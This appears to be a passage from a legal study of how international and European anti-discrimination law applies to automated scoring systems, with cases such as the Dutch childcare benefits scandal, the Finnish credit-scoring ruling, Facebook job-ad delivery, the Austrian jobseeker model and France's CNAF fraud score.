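Spain made that argument in *Williams Lecraft v. Spain*, which the UN Human Rights Committee decided in 2009. Rosalind Williams Lecraft, a black Spanish citizen born in the United States, got off a train in Valladolid in 1992 with her husband and son. A police officer asked for her identity card and nobody else's. He said he had orders to check "coloured people" in particular because many of them were illegal immigrants. Spain's Constitutional Court later found no discrimination, reasoning that the police had used her race only as a sign that she was more likely to be foreign. The government also told the Committee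 that few black people lived in Spain and that much illegal immigration came from sub-Saharan Africa.

The designer of a risk model would similarly defend a feature by pointing out that it improves predictions. The Committee did not dispute the prediction and accepted that controlling immigration was a legitimate aim, but held that physical or ethnic characteristics should not by themselves count as a sign of illegal presence. It reasoned that such checks harm people's dignity and spread xenophobia. More accurate statistics would remove neither harm. The Committee found a violation of Article 26 and told Spain to apologise publicly. Two members dissented, but only because the complainant had waited almost six years to complain.

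The phrase "by themselves", like "to a decisive extent", leaves open whether a protected characteristic may be one factor among several. Dutch courts have disagreed about this. In 2021 the district court in The Hague allowed the border police to use ethnicity as one of several indicators when choosing travellers to check, and in 2023 the court of appeal forbade it. The appeal court's rule is much easier to apply to software. In a model with fifty features, ethnicity may never look decisive, yet a difference of a few points in the score will change the outcome for everyone near the threshold.

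Applicants also have to prove why an official chose them. In 2015, police stopped Mohamed Shee Wa Baile, a Swiss citizen, at Zürich's main railway station. He said they checked nobody else in an almost entirely white crowd. A Swiss administrative court found the check unlawful but left open whether his skin colour had been the reason. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Police failed to observe non-discrimination principle during identity check* (2024), its judges presumed discrimination from the circumstances, supported by international bodies' reports of racial profiling in Switzerland, and the government could not rebut the presumption. They also criticised Switzerland for having too few legal and administrative safeguards against such checks.

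In *Seydi and Others v. France* (2025), only one of six applicants won. The Court rejected the other five complaints because each police stop had some legal basis and none of the men had identified a comparator. The successful applicant, Karim Touil, hadn't identified one either, but police had stopped him three times in ten days, once without any legal basis, and an officer had slapped him. These facts, together with official reports and statistics on profiling in France, were enough to shift the burden of proof. Reuters' *Europe's top rights court rules against France in racial profiling case* (2025) described the judgment as the first of its kind against France.

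Khanna (2025), discussing *Seydi and Others v. France*, objects that French police keep no written record of their checks, so nobody can show whom they did not check. She also points out that the Court, in declaring statistics insufficient on their own, cited an earlier judgment that describes a move towards relying on them. The first objection is hard to answer because the state decides whether to keep records.

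A scoring system should leave better evidence because it usually logs everyone it scores, including the people it does not select. But the log helps only if someone can add each person's ethnicity. A gap in selection rates may still not be enough for a complaint of direct discrimination, because the Court said in *Seydi* that its sole concern was whether skin colour had motivated each individual check. The complaint may also need evidence such as the program's code or the instructions to staff.

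### Why race does not fit a data field

A dataset with an ethnicity column normally gives each person one value, which depends on who supplied it. For example, a Dutch woman might have grandparents who came from Suriname and parents who were born in Amsterdam. Official statistics based on her parents' birthplaces would class her as having a Dutch background. She might describe herself as Surinamese in a survey, and a police officer might see a black woman. All three descriptions can be correct. The officer's impression is the most relevant when testing police checks, but the official classification would be better when testing a model that uses parents' birthplaces.

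The available categories can be discriminatory. Bosnia and Herzegovina's constitution reserved the highest elected offices for people who declared themselves Bosniak, Croat or Serb. In *Sejdić and Finci v. Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2009), a Roma man and a Jewish man challenged their exclusion from these offices, and the European Court of Human Rights ruled in their favour. An auditor who groups Roma and Jews as "other" does much less harm than the constitution did, but cannot tell whether a system treats the two groups differently.

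People may also object to being placed in any category. *Molla Sali v. Greece* (2018) concerned a widow whose inheritance the Greek courts had decided under Islamic law, although her husband had made an ordinary civil will. The Strasbourg Court held that members of a minority have a right to choose not to be treated as members. A statistical estimate in an audit is far less intrusive than the separate legal regime imposed in that case, but the ruling is still a reason not to store guesses about ethnicity in a person's permanent file.

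Birthplace is a common substitute for ethnicity, but EU law does not equate the two. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), a Danish lender asked a Danish citizen for extra identification because he was born in Bosnia. The EU Court of Justice held that a country of birth does not by itself establish an ethnic origin. An auditor who finds a gap between foreign-born and native-born people has therefore not yet shown ethnic discrimination.

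Where authorities do record race, an audit can find racial differences in the results of a system that never uses race. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2020) describes COMPAS, a program that some American courts use to predict reoffending. Race is not one of its inputs. In 2016 the journalist Julia Angwin and her colleagues found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had labelled black people as higher risk almost twice as often as white people. They could make this comparison because a Florida sheriff's office had recorded a race for every defendant; most European authorities keep no such records. The Florida entries reflect how officials classified the defendants, which may differ from how the defendants saw themselves.

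### National origin and nationality

Nationality, in the sense of citizenship, is a legal status that a state grants and a person can change. National origin is the country or people that someone comes from, and it stays the same when their citizenship changes. The International Court of Justice relied on this distinction in 2021, when it held that "national origin" in the UN convention against racial discrimination does not include current nationality. The ECHR and the ICCPR also list only national origin, but their supervisory bodies protect nationality too. The UN Human Rights Committee treated nationality as an "other status" in *Gueye*, and the European Court of Human Rights requires very weighty reasons for a difference in treatment based on nationality alone.

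*Gaygusuz v. Austria* (1996) was about nationality. The Austrian authorities refused emergency assistance to a Turkish man who had worked in Austria and paid unemployment insurance contributions, because he was not an Austrian citizen. An Austrian citizen with Turkish parents would have qualified. The Court found a violation.

The Danish rule challenged in *Biao v. Denmark* (2016) made it hard for a couple to live in Denmark if their combined ties to another country were stronger than their ties to Denmark, but it exempted anyone who had been a Danish citizen for 28 years. People born Danish qualified for the exemption at 28, while Ousmane Biao, who was born in Togo and became Danish in 2002, would have had to wait until he was 59. Citizenship could not explain the difference, because both groups were Danish. The Grand Chamber found that the rule mainly disadvantaged Danes of foreign ethnic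 origin and that Denmark had not justified it.

A nationality column would show Gaygusuz as a foreigner but Biao as Danish. An auditor would need birthplaces or dates of naturalisation to find people in Biao's position.

Judges have disagreed about how much it matters that a person could apply for citizenship. In *Andrejeva v. Latvia* (2009), a permanent resident without citizenship received a lower pension because Latvia did not count some of her years of work in the Soviet era. The Court refused to count the option of becoming Latvian against her, reasoning that doing so would make Article 14 meaningless. In *Savickis*, the pension case that Latvia won thirteen years later, the Court accepted that personal choice could matter, especially for financial benefits.

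*Savickis* makes it easier to defend rules that give citizens more generous benefits, but it offers little support for treating foreigners as more likely to commit fraud. Latvia was deciding which obligations it had to take over after an unlawful occupation, whereas a fraud model that uses nationality affects who is suspected.

### The Dutch childcare benefits case

The Dutch state subsidises childcare for parents who work or study and live in the country legally. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains that low-income families could recover up to 96% of their costs, compared with a third for high-income families. The tax authority paid in advance and calculated the final amount later. When it decided that families had not been entitled to the money, the poorest parents therefore had to repay the largest share of their costs.

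In 2013 the authority introduced a "risk classification model" that scored applications for the likelihood that they were incorrect. As the model learned from experience, it could change how it worked without a programmer changing the code. Officials investigated applicants with high scores, whose payments stopped as soon as the model selected them. The officials could not see which information had produced a score. They also had a bad incentive, because the authority had to prove that its fraud detection recovered enough money to pay for itself.

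The model used Dutch citizenship (yes or no) as an input and gave higher risk scores to applicants without it. Amnesty International calls this racial profiling because it believes the authority used nationality to pick out ethnic groups it associated with fraud. The complaint about nationality is legally simpler, because applicants did not need to be Dutch to qualify for the benefit and the authority would have needed very weighty reasons to treat foreigners as more suspect. The complaint about ethnic origin requires a further argument, because the yes-or-no field would count a Dutch citizen who also held a Moroccan passport as Dutch.

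Besides its childcare benefits system, the Dutch tax authority kept a blacklist of about 270,000 people it suspected of fraud. WTOP's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022) reports an internal investigation which found that managers had told staff to use nationality and appearance to judge the risk of fraud. A news article in the AI Incident Database adds that the authority paid particular attention to Turkish and Moroccan nationality, and that being on the blacklist raised a parent's score in the childcare system. If both reports are right, a Dutch citizen could receive a higher score because an official thought she looked foreign, even though the system recorded her citizenship correctly.

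*Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (NL Times, 2020) summarises the Dutch data protection authority's findings on how the tax authority handled nationality. The tax authority should have deleted its records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities in 2014, but in May 2018 it still held them for more than 1.4 million people. The regulator called this processing "unlawful, discriminatory, and therefore improper". According to the GDPR Enforcement Tracker, a database of privacy fines, the regulator considered the data unnecessary for assessing applications, combating organised fraud and the automatic risk classification.

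The regulator fined the finance minister €2.75 million in 2021. The following year it imposed another fine of €3.7 million for the blacklist. The European Data Protection Board's *Tax Administration fined for fraud 'black list'* notes that the list had no statutory basis and often contained incorrect data. One part of the state paid both fines to another. But data protection law made the case easier to prove, because the regulator could ask whether the tax authority needed the information without first finding a comparator or measuring the effect on an ethnic group.

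The authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents. It could demand the whole benefit back at once over a missing signature or a late contribution to the childcare costs. Families lost their homes or fell into debt, and some broke up. Amnesty International found that the accusations fell disproportionately on ethnic minorities, but it does not attribute all the harm to the model. The recovery rules were ruinous for parents of any nationality. Nobody has established how many parents would have escaped investigation without the citizenship field, which would require scoring the old applications again with the field removed.

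A parliamentary committee published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month. The government offered each victim a fixed €30,000, with a further procedure for larger losses. By 2025 the state had recognised roughly 40,000 parents as victims. Amnesty International criticised the fixed sum because it did not compensate people separately for discrimination. In 2022 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the national equality body, concluded that the authority had checked parents of foreign origin more often than others, and that this was enough to presume discrimination unless the authority could prove otherwise.

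Such systems are still in use despite the case. NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026) reports that a Dutch state commission on discrimination and racism has asked the government to stop profiling citizens through large-scale data analysis to detect fraud and crime.

### Language

French-speaking parents in the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium brought the first major case about language, seeking state funding for schools that taught in French. In the *Belgian Linguistic* case (1968), the Court found it reasonable for Belgium to provide public education in each largely monolingual region only in that region's language, since parents remained free to use private schools. It found one violation, by eight votes to seven, because French-language schools in six municipalities near Brussels excluded children whose parents lived elsewhere,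 while Dutch-language classes there accepted children from anywhere.

The main dispute since then has been whether the ground gives people a right to use their own language. The Court has repeatedly held that it does not. Nobody can insist on dealing with a public office in a language of their choice, and in *Valiullina and Others v. Latvia* (2023) the Court let Latvia teach more subjects in Latvian and fewer in Russian. But a state that has accepted a language must not penalise the people who use it. In *Paun Jovanović v. Serbia* (2023) the Court found discrimination because a judge had stopped a lawyer from speaking one of the two official variants of Serbian.

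The UN Human Rights Committee went somewhat further in *Diergaardt v. Namibia* (2000). Namibia had made English its only official language and had told civil servants not to answer in Afrikaans, even when they could. The Committee found a violation of Article 26. Under either body's approach, an office is probably allowed to offer an online form only in the national language. Giving applicants a worse score for their mother tongue is harder to defend, because the office is then using language to predict their behaviour.

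Most public databases contain only indirect signs of a person's language, such as a request for an interpreter or the language setting on an account. Finland, which has two national languages, Finnish and Swedish, records each resident's mother tongue in its population register. A lender there could therefore include language in a credit score.

In 2015 a man in Finland tried to buy building materials online on credit, and the lender, Svea Ekonomi, refused. It had found no payment defaults in his credit record, but it also scored applicants on their sex, age, mother tongue and place of residence, according to how common defaults were in each group. Men received fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers fewer than Swedish speakers. The man was a Finnish speaker living in a rural area, and his total fell below the lender's threshold. He would have got the credit if he had been a woman or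 a Swedish speaker.

The Non-Discrimination Ombudsman took the case to Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal, which ruled against the lender in March 2018. The tribunal found direct discrimination on several grounds and ordered the lender to stop the practice, with a fine of €100,000 if it did not comply. It objected mainly that the lender had judged the man by other people's payment behaviour instead of assessing his own income and finances.

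Suppose that 8% of Finnish speakers and 4% of Swedish speakers have a payment default. Defaults would be twice as common among Finnish speakers, but the 92% of Finnish speakers without one would also lose points. The lender had better evidence about this applicant, his clean record, and could have asked about his income.

The ruling does not outlaw statistics. As a lender might point out, every credit score relies on other people's behaviour, since the weight given to a missed payment also comes from data on past customers. But a missed payment is some evidence of how this applicant has handled debt, and he could have avoided it. His mother tongue gives the lender no information about his finances once it can look at them directly.

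The decision also shows that a protected ground covers all the groups it distinguishes, including those not usually seen as vulnerable. Finnish speakers are the large majority in Finland, and fairness researchers do not usually look first for harm to men. An auditor who tested the lender's system only for harm to women and Swedish speakers would have found that it favoured both groups.

### Religion, political opinion and national minorities

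Under both treaties, the freedom to hold a religion or an opinion is absolute, but states may restrict how people express or act on it for reasons such as public safety or the rights of others. It is therefore very hard to justify treating people differently for their beliefs alone, and easier to justify a difference that results from a rule about conduct.

The European Court of Human Rights reached different results in two family cases involving Jehovah's Witnesses. In *Hoffmann v. Austria* (1993), a mother had lost custody of her children largely because of her religion. The Court held that a distinction based essentially on religion alone was unacceptable. In *T.C. v. Italy* (2022), an Italian court had ordered a father not to actively involve his young daughter, who was being raised Catholic, in his religious practice. The European Court accepted this order, which limited what he did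 with the child and could be reviewed later.

The distinction is less clear when a rule about conduct affects almost nobody outside one religion. France's ban on covering the face in public applies to everyone, but it mainly affects Muslim women who wear a full-face veil. In *S.A.S. v. France* (2014), the Strasbourg Court acknowledged this effect but considered the ban justified. The UN Human Rights Committee disagreed in *Yaker v. France* (2018), finding that the same law discriminated on grounds of sex and religion. A fairness test can measure such a rule's effect on Muslim women, but the two bodies agreed about that effect and disagreed about whether the ban was justified.

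Automated systems usually hold records of conduct, such as a donation, a request for time off on a religious holiday or an airline meal order, and rarely have direct access to belief. These records are unreliable evidence of belief, because a passenger can order a kosher meal without being Jewish and many Jewish passengers do not order one. The treaties also protect atheists, people indifferent to religion and followers of new religions, all of whom a short list of major faiths would miss.

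Political opinion leaves similar traces in party membership lists and social media posts. The European Court of Human Rights has decided few cases on this ground, partly because motives are difficult to prove. In *Bakradze v. Georgia* (2024), a former judge had criticised the state of the judiciary, and Georgia's High Council of Justice then declined to reappoint her. She presented enough evidence to suggest bias, and the Court found a violation because the Georgian courts had not required the council to disprove it. If a scoring system rejected someone because of a political post on social media, that person would also need the burden of proof to shift to the operator, since only the operator would know what data the system had used.

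The Court has never defined "national minority" or found discrimination solely on that ground. It generally decides such cases under ethnicity, religion or language. States disagree about which groups qualify. Germany officially recognises four national minorities (the Danes, the Frisians, the Sorbs, and the German Sinti and Roma), while France recognises none. A German citizen of Turkish descent would therefore do better to base a discrimination claim on ethnic origin.

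Official registers of minorities may also miss many of their members, because registration is often voluntary and can bring disadvantages. In Hungary, voters who registered as members of a national minority could vote only for that minority's single list of candidates. In *Bakirdzi and E.C. v. Hungary* (2022), the Court found that this left them no real choice, compromised the secrecy of their vote and gave the smaller minorities no chance of winning a seat. An audit that used the register would not count voters who stayed off it for those reasons as members of the minority.

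### Screening air passengers

The EU Court of Justice considered several of these grounds together in *Ligue des droits humains* (case C-817/19, 2022). A 2016 EU directive requires airlines to send passengers' booking data to a special unit in each member state. The unit looks for possible terrorists and serious criminals by comparing the data with police databases and with criteria it has set in advance. The data include itineraries and payment details, and can reveal what passengers eat and whom they travel with.

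The directive forbids criteria based on race or ethnic origin, political opinions, religion or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, health, or sexual life or orientation. The Court upheld the directive but interpreted it strictly. Even neutrally worded criteria must not put people with these characteristics at a particular disadvantage. The criteria must also take account of circumstances that point away from suspicion, and an official must review every match individually. The Court stressed that the automated matches were often wrong, since officials who reviewed them in 2018 and 2019 rejected at least five out of six.

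It also ruled out self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention. It reasoned in part that people cannot effectively challenge a match if nobody can explain why the program produced it. The Dutch childcare model also adjusted itself and gave officials a score without reasons.

The directive's list omits nationality, sex and language, although the booking data can include the first two. The directive therefore does not automatically forbid a criterion based on nationality, but such a criterion could still be unlawful if it mainly affected people of a particular ethnic origin. In *Memedova and Others v. North Macedonia* (2023), for example, the Interior Ministry had told border guards to look out for citizens who might seek asylum abroad. The instructions did not mention ethnicity, but the guards stopped a disproportionate number of Roma from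 leaving, and the Strasbourg Court found discrimination.

The applicants in *Memedova* could rely on national and international reports about the treatment of Roma at the border. A passenger-screening unit would find it harder to check its own criteria for a similar effect. It would need to know the religion or ethnic origin of both the passengers it selected and those it let through, but the directive requires it to delete any data that reveal this information.

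## Sex, property, social origin, birth, and the grounds courts have added

Bias by sex is easier to test for than bias by religion or ethnic origin, because most official files record sex, so an auditor can usually compare men with women without guessing. Property, social origin and birth are also on both treaty lists, but courts have said much less about them. They matter for software because welfare offices score people largely on information about money and family.

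### Sex, sexual orientation and gender identity

Many of the European Court of Human Rights' leading cases on sex concern rules that openly treated men and women differently. In *Abdulaziz, Cabales and Balkandali v. the United Kingdom* (1985), Britain had made it easier for men settled in the country to bring in their wives than for settled women to bring in their husbands. The government argued that immigrant husbands were more likely than immigrant wives to compete for jobs. The Court accepted that more men than women worked, but considered the difference too small to justify the rule. It required "very weighty reasons" for treating people differently by sex, and later extended this requirement to other suspect grounds. The ground also protects men. In *Konstantin Markin v. Russia* (2012), the Court found a violation because Russia gave three years' parental leave to servicewomen but not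 to servicemen.

The UN Human Rights Committee widened the ground of sex in *Toonen v. Australia* (1994). Nicholas Toonen, a gay rights campaigner, complained about a Tasmanian law that made sex between consenting men a crime, although the police had never charged him under it. The Australian government asked the Committee whether sexual orientation was an "other status". The Committee replied that "sex" in Articles 2(1) and 26 includes sexual orientation, but it gave no reasons. The US Supreme Court did give reasons in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), a case about American employment law. The Court reasoned that an employer who dismisses a man for being attracted to men, but would keep a woman attracted to men, has taken the man's sex into account.

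The European Court of Human Rights protects sexual orientation on a different legal basis. In *Salgueiro da Silva Mouta v. Portugal* (1999), a Portuguese court had denied a father custody of his daughter partly because he lived with a man. The European Court held that Article 14 covers sexual orientation because its list of grounds is only illustrative. It now requires very weighty reasons for treating people differently based on sexual orientation, so the difference in legal basis has little practical effect.

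The UN Human Rights Committee added gender identity to the protected grounds in *G. v. Australia* (2017). New South Wales refused to change the sex on a transgender woman's birth certificate unless she divorced her wife. The Committee found that this discriminated against her on the basis of marital status and gender identity.

Lawyers now disagree about whether "sex" in discrimination law means only biological sex. The UK Supreme Court unanimously adopted the biological reading in *For Women Scotland* (2025), which concerned Britain's Equality Act and not a treaty. It held that a transgender woman is not a woman under the Act, even if she has a certificate recognising her as female. The judges reasoned that the Act's rules on pregnancy make sense only for biological women, and that the alternative reading would divide transgender women into two legal categories according to whether they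 held a certificate. Because the certificate is confidential, a hospital or gym could not tell who belonged in which category. Transgender people remain protected under a separate ground, gender reassignment. Reem Alsalem, the UN Special Rapporteur on violence against women, made a similar argument about the UN convention on women's rights in 2024, saying that the states that drafted it used "sex" in its ordinary, biological sense.

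Supporters of a wider reading start from the purpose of the ban. In *P. v. S. and Cornwall County Council* (1996), an employer dismissed a manager who had announced she would undergo gender reassignment. The EU Court of Justice held that this was sex discrimination, because the employer treated her worse than people of the sex it had previously taken her to be. In *Christine Goodwin v. the United Kingdom* (2002), the Strasbourg Court also refused to apply purely biological criteria to the words "men and women" in the Convention's right to marry. On this view, people discriminate because of how they expect men and women to look and live, and a biological definition leaves out much of this discrimination.

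The dispute matters most for single-sex services and quotas. It matters less when a system penalises transgender people, who can rely on gender identity or gender reassignment under either reading. It would also hardly change the statistics for men and women. In the 2021 census of England and Wales, 0.5% of people aged 16 and over said that their gender differed from their sex at birth, and statisticians suspect that some of them misunderstood the question. Because the group is so small, a comparison of men and women cannot reveal harm to transgender people. An auditor would have to identify them separately, and many have good reasons not to tell a benefits office that they are transgender.

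### Facebook's job adverts

A recent decision on sex discrimination concerns how Facebook's software distributes job adverts. Dotto (2025), in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*, reports that the campaign group Global Witness bought Facebook adverts for job vacancies in six countries. In its first British test, in 2021, the group asked Facebook only to show the adverts to adults in the country and to maximise clicks. Men made up 96% of the people who saw an advert for mechanics, and women made up 95% of those who saw one for nursery nurses. If equal numbers of men and women were using Facebook, a man was 24 times as likely as a woman to see the mechanic's job.

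The Clara Wichmann Foundation, a Dutch women's rights organisation, and Global Witness took the matter to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. On 18 February 2025 the Institute ruled against Meta, Facebook's owner. It found indirect discrimination, according to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*. The Institute concluded that the algorithm reinforced stereotypes by mainly showing women in the Netherlands "typically female professions". According to Dotto, it held that Meta should have monitored the algorithm and adjusted it to prevent this.

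Past clicks on adverts for mechanics partly reflect who already does these jobs, and a woman who would have applied cannot click on an advert she never sees. Both points weaken the answer Meta could give, that more men than women click on these adverts and the software merely predicts interest. A woman who never sees the advert is also unlikely to complain, because she doesn't know about the vacancy. Dutch law solves that problem by letting an organisation bring the case without an individual victim. Neither the European Court of Human Rights nor the UN Human Rights Committee could have heard this complaint.

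The Institute's decisions do not bind companies. In the United States, Meta accepted firmer duties in a 2022 settlement with the Justice Department over housing adverts. It agreed to compare the people an advertiser had chosen as eligible to see an advert with those who saw it, and to correct the difference. By the end of 2023, the gap between the sexes had to be no more than 10% for almost 92% of the adverts covered. Meta can therefore measure and reduce this kind of skew, so the skew is harder to defend in Europe.

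### Property and social origin

The leading case on property, *Chassagnou and Others v. France* (1999), concerned a 1964 French law that made the owners of small plots transfer their hunting rights to a local association, whose members could then hunt on the land. Owners of larger estates, normally at least 20 hectares, could refuse. Small landowners who opposed hunting on ethical grounds challenged the law, and the Grand Chamber found discrimination on the ground of property because only large landowners could keep hunters off their land as a matter of conscience. The Grand Chamber limited this ruling in *Chabauty v. France* (2012), where a small landowner had no ethical objection to hunting. It found that France could justify treating him differently in order to manage game over larger areas.

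The ground of property protects the rich as well as the poor. In *James and Others v. the United Kingdom* (1986), the trustees of the Duke of Westminster's family estate challenged a law that let long-term tenants buy their houses in central London. They alleged discrimination on the ground of property and lost only because the European Court of Human Rights found the law justified. The UN's General Comment No. 20 on economic and social rights counts income as "property" and also covers people who have no property. The European Court has not adopted such a broad definition.

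The same comment defines social origin as inherited social status. The European Court of Human Rights has hardly developed this ground, even in cases mainly about poverty. In *Garib v. the Netherlands* (2017), Rotterdam refused to let a single mother move to another home in her own neighbourhood because she had not lived in the region for the required six years and her income came from benefits, not work. The Grand Chamber found no violation of her freedom to choose where to live, by twelve votes to five, and did not consider Article 14 because she had raised discrimination too late. In *Lăcătuş v. Switzerland* (2021), Geneva had fined a destitute Roma woman 500 francs for begging and jailed her for five days when she could not pay. The Court found a breach of her right to private life and saw no need to examine discrimination separately.

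### The dispute over poverty

Whether poverty is a protected ground therefore depends on the law a claimant can use. The EU equality directives do not cover it. *Achieving Socio-Economic Parity through the Lens of EU AI Act* (Roy and Papadopoulos, 2025) cites a 2019 survey in which ten of the 27 member states had a related ground in national law. The wording varied from "social status" in Bulgaria to "financial status" in Hungary. Since 2016, France has forbidden discrimination based on a person's particular economic vulnerability.

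Olivier De Schutter, then the UN Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty, argued for recognition in a 2022 report to the General Assembly. He said that people in poverty face a distinct prejudice, which he called "povertyism", from landlords, employers, schools and officials. Higher benefits do not help people who never apply because they expect officials to humiliate them. He also argued that laws covering race and sex miss part of the harm, because a poor person from the majority population has no other ground to use.

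People can become richer or poorer, while race and sex are usually fixed, but this is a weak argument under the treaties against protecting economic status. Religion can change too, and the Strasbourg Court accepted a temporary status in *D.A. and R.A.*, the benefit-cap case. Another objection is that protection would threaten means-tested benefits, which treat people differently because of their income. De Schutter's proposed ground, "socioeconomic disadvantage", avoids most of this difficulty, because a rich person could not use it to challenge help for the poor. Even under a neutral ground such as "income", a state could easily justify such help.

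The breadth of poverty as a ground is a more serious problem. In *San Antonio Independent School District v. Rodriguez* (1973), the US Supreme Court refused to give poor families special constitutional protection against unequal school funding, partly because it could not define the disadvantaged class. Almost every flat fee burdens people with little money more heavily. If poverty supported claims of indirect discrimination, a court could have to examine bus fares, passport charges and sales taxes. It could keep such cases manageable by reviewing them leniently, but the benefit-cap families lost under lenient review even after winning recognition of their status.

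Recognizing poverty as a protected ground would help most against rules that treat poverty as a sign of bad character. A fraud score that rises as income falls is one such rule, whereas a passport fee implies nothing about the character of people who struggle to pay it. It is reasonable to expect a state that uses such a score to show that poorer people are in fact more likely to commit fraud and that it needs to act on this.

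### The Austrian jobseeker model

Poverty is often only one of several disadvantages that a welfare system records. In 2018 Austria's public employment service, AMS, published part of a model for predicting jobseekers' chances of finding work. A research company, Synthesis Forschung, had built it from earlier jobseekers' records. The inputs included sex, age, citizenship, education, health, care duties, past employment and local job market conditions. The service planned to concentrate its support on people with middling chances. Those with good chances would get less because they would probably find work anyway, and those with poor chances would move to cheaper forms of help.

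The model was a logistic regression, which adds a positive or negative weight for each characteristic and converts the total into a probability. The odds of finding work are the chance of finding it divided by the chance of not finding it, so a 66% chance means odds of about 1.9. A weight of *w* multiplies a person's odds by *e* to the power *w*. The table shows some weights from the published formula for forecasting short-term employment. The right-hand column compares a person who has the characteristic with an otherwise identical person in the comparison group.

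| Characteristic | Compared with | Weight | Change in the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | Male | −0.14 | −13% |
| Care duties (counted for women only) | No care duties | −0.15 | −14% |
| Aged 50 or over | Under 30 | −0.70 | −50% |
| Health impairment | No impairment | −0.67 | −49% |
| Citizen of another EU country | Austrian | +0.16 | +17% |
| Citizen of a non-EU country | Austrian | −0.05 | −5% |

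Suppose a father has a predicted chance of 66%, the minimum for the group with good chances. A mother with the same record would lose 0.29 for being a woman with care duties, and her predicted chance would be 59%. That would put her in the middle group, where she would receive more support than him. Near the lower threshold, a similar deduction would instead reduce her support. That threshold depended on a separate, long-term forecast, so the published weights do not show how many women would have lost or gained support.

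Xenidis writes that the prototype discriminated against single mothers and jobseekers with a migration background, among others. The weights clearly show unequal treatment of women with care duties, but the effect on support is less certain. Johannes Kopf, the head of AMS, defended the model as a description of an unequal labour market. That may be true, but the legal objection to treating an individual woman as less employable because of her sex remains. The EU Court of Justice rejected a similar use of averages in *Test-Achats* (2011), when it struck down a rule that let insurers charge men and women different premiums.

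No court has decided whether the Austrian model discriminated. The data protection authority prohibited it in August 2020, before its planned nationwide launch. The Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban that December, but in December 2023 the Supreme Administrative Court overturned that ruling and sent the case back. The lower court had to examine whether the score in practice determined the human adviser's decision. If it did, EU data protection law could treat the result as an automated decision, which needs a specific legal basis.

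### Dutch and French fraud scores

The Dutch government used a program called System Risk Indication, or SyRI, to look for benefit fraud, tax fraud and breaches of labour law. It could link seventeen categories of data, including work, fines, taxes, property, debts, benefits, education and health insurance. Local authorities used it on particular areas, such as two poor neighbourhoods in Rotterdam, so people could be included in the analysis just because they lived there.

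In February 2020 the district court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI breached the right to private life in Article 8 of the ECHR. The state had kept the risk model and its indicators secret, so the judges could not check whether the intrusion was proportionate. They recognised a danger that the system would link people to fraud because of low socio-economic status or an immigrant background. Philip Alston, De Schutter's predecessor, had raised this point in a submission to the court. But the judges made no finding of discrimination, and the government did not appeal. Because the model was secret, nobody could calculate how much more often any group came under suspicion.

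The French case may go further because the claimants have seen some of the code. France's national family benefits fund, CNAF, has used a risk score since 2010 to look for people it has overpaid. According to Amnesty International's *France* (2024), the score runs from zero to one, and people with higher scores are more likely to be investigated. The digital rights group La Quadrature du Net leads the challenge. Its *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) reports that the program processes data on more than 32 million people and calculates over 13 million scores each month. Low income, unemployment, minimum income benefit and disability benefits all raise the score. The anti-racism network ENAR is also a claimant, and its *Strategic litigation against the CNAF's algorithm* (2026) lists receiving three or more benefits as another factor that raises the score.

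In October 2024, fifteen organisations asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to annul CNAF's refusal to abandon the score, and ten more joined the case in January 2026. Xenidis lists sex, family status, age and disability among the grounds. In their reply brief, La Quadrature du Net and the other claimants argue that targeting single-parent families is direct sex discrimination. More than four in five single parents in France are mothers, but a single father would receive the same points, so a claim of indirect discrimination looks easier to win. Either argument puts more pressure on the state than a claim based only on poverty.

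CNAF's data also allow a useful comparison between richer and poorer recipients, because it pays family allowances to parents with two or more children whatever they earn. In a programme only for the poor, everyone the office scores has a low income. CNAF could argue that poorer households depend on benefits that change with their income, so mistakes are more common in their files. That would help explain a higher rate of overpayments, but it would not show that these households are dishonest.

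The claimants have support from France's ombudsman, the Défenseur des droits. La Quadrature du Net reports that the ombudsman's October 2025 opinion confirmed that the score discriminated. The claimants also rely on an internal CNAF study from 2025, which they say recognised discriminatory effects. The clearest public figure concerns corrections to income declarations, which France now fills in for benefit recipients in advance and in which recipients can report errors. According to CNAF (2025), a household that reported a downward discrepancy of €150 in each of at least two declarations was 2.9 times as likely to be selected for checks by the score. CNAF considers most such reports mistaken. The figure does not measure how the score affects women or disabled people.

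CNAF introduced a new version in January 2026 and published its source code. CNAF (2026) describes the score as an aid that helps inspectors find the files most at risk, alongside checks that staff start after noticing an inconsistency. In April 2026 CNAF presented the new version as more transparent and reported that it had detected €508.8 million of fraud in 2025, up from €449.2 million. Those results predate the new version and come from all types of checks, so they are little evidence of its value. The published code is of limited use for the original complaint because CNAF was using the 2018 version when it made the disputed decision. La Quadrature du Net (2026) asked for that version in January.

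CNAF's ethics working group has discussed choosing files at random, a debate its minutes describe as hard to avoid (CNAF, 2025). Random selection would probably find fewer errors per check, but it would spread the burden evenly. The minutes also warn of a real risk that courts will regard selection as automated if the score determines the outcome, even when humans are involved. The same question is unresolved in the Austrian case.

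The claimants expected a hearing in spring 2026. By November there were no reports of a judgment.

### Birth, descent and caste

The Strasbourg Court has a much clearer position on birth than on social origin. When Paula Marckx, an unmarried Belgian journalist, had a daughter in 1973, Belgian law did not automatically recognise her as the child's mother. She had to acknowledge the girl formally, and even then her daughter had weaker inheritance rights than a child of married parents. The government argued that the law protected the traditional family. In *Marckx v. Belgium* (1979) the Court accepted that aim but held that a state may not pursue it by disadvantaging families outside marriage.

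In *Inze v. Austria* (1987), the Court required very weighty reasons for treating people differently because their parents were unmarried. It extended this protection to adopted children in *Pla and Puncernau v. Andorra* (2004), after Andorran courts interpreted a will to exclude an adopted grandson. States have repealed most laws that made such distinctions, and few databases contain a field for legitimacy. Family data can still have a similar effect, for example if a program adds risk points because a child's parents never married.

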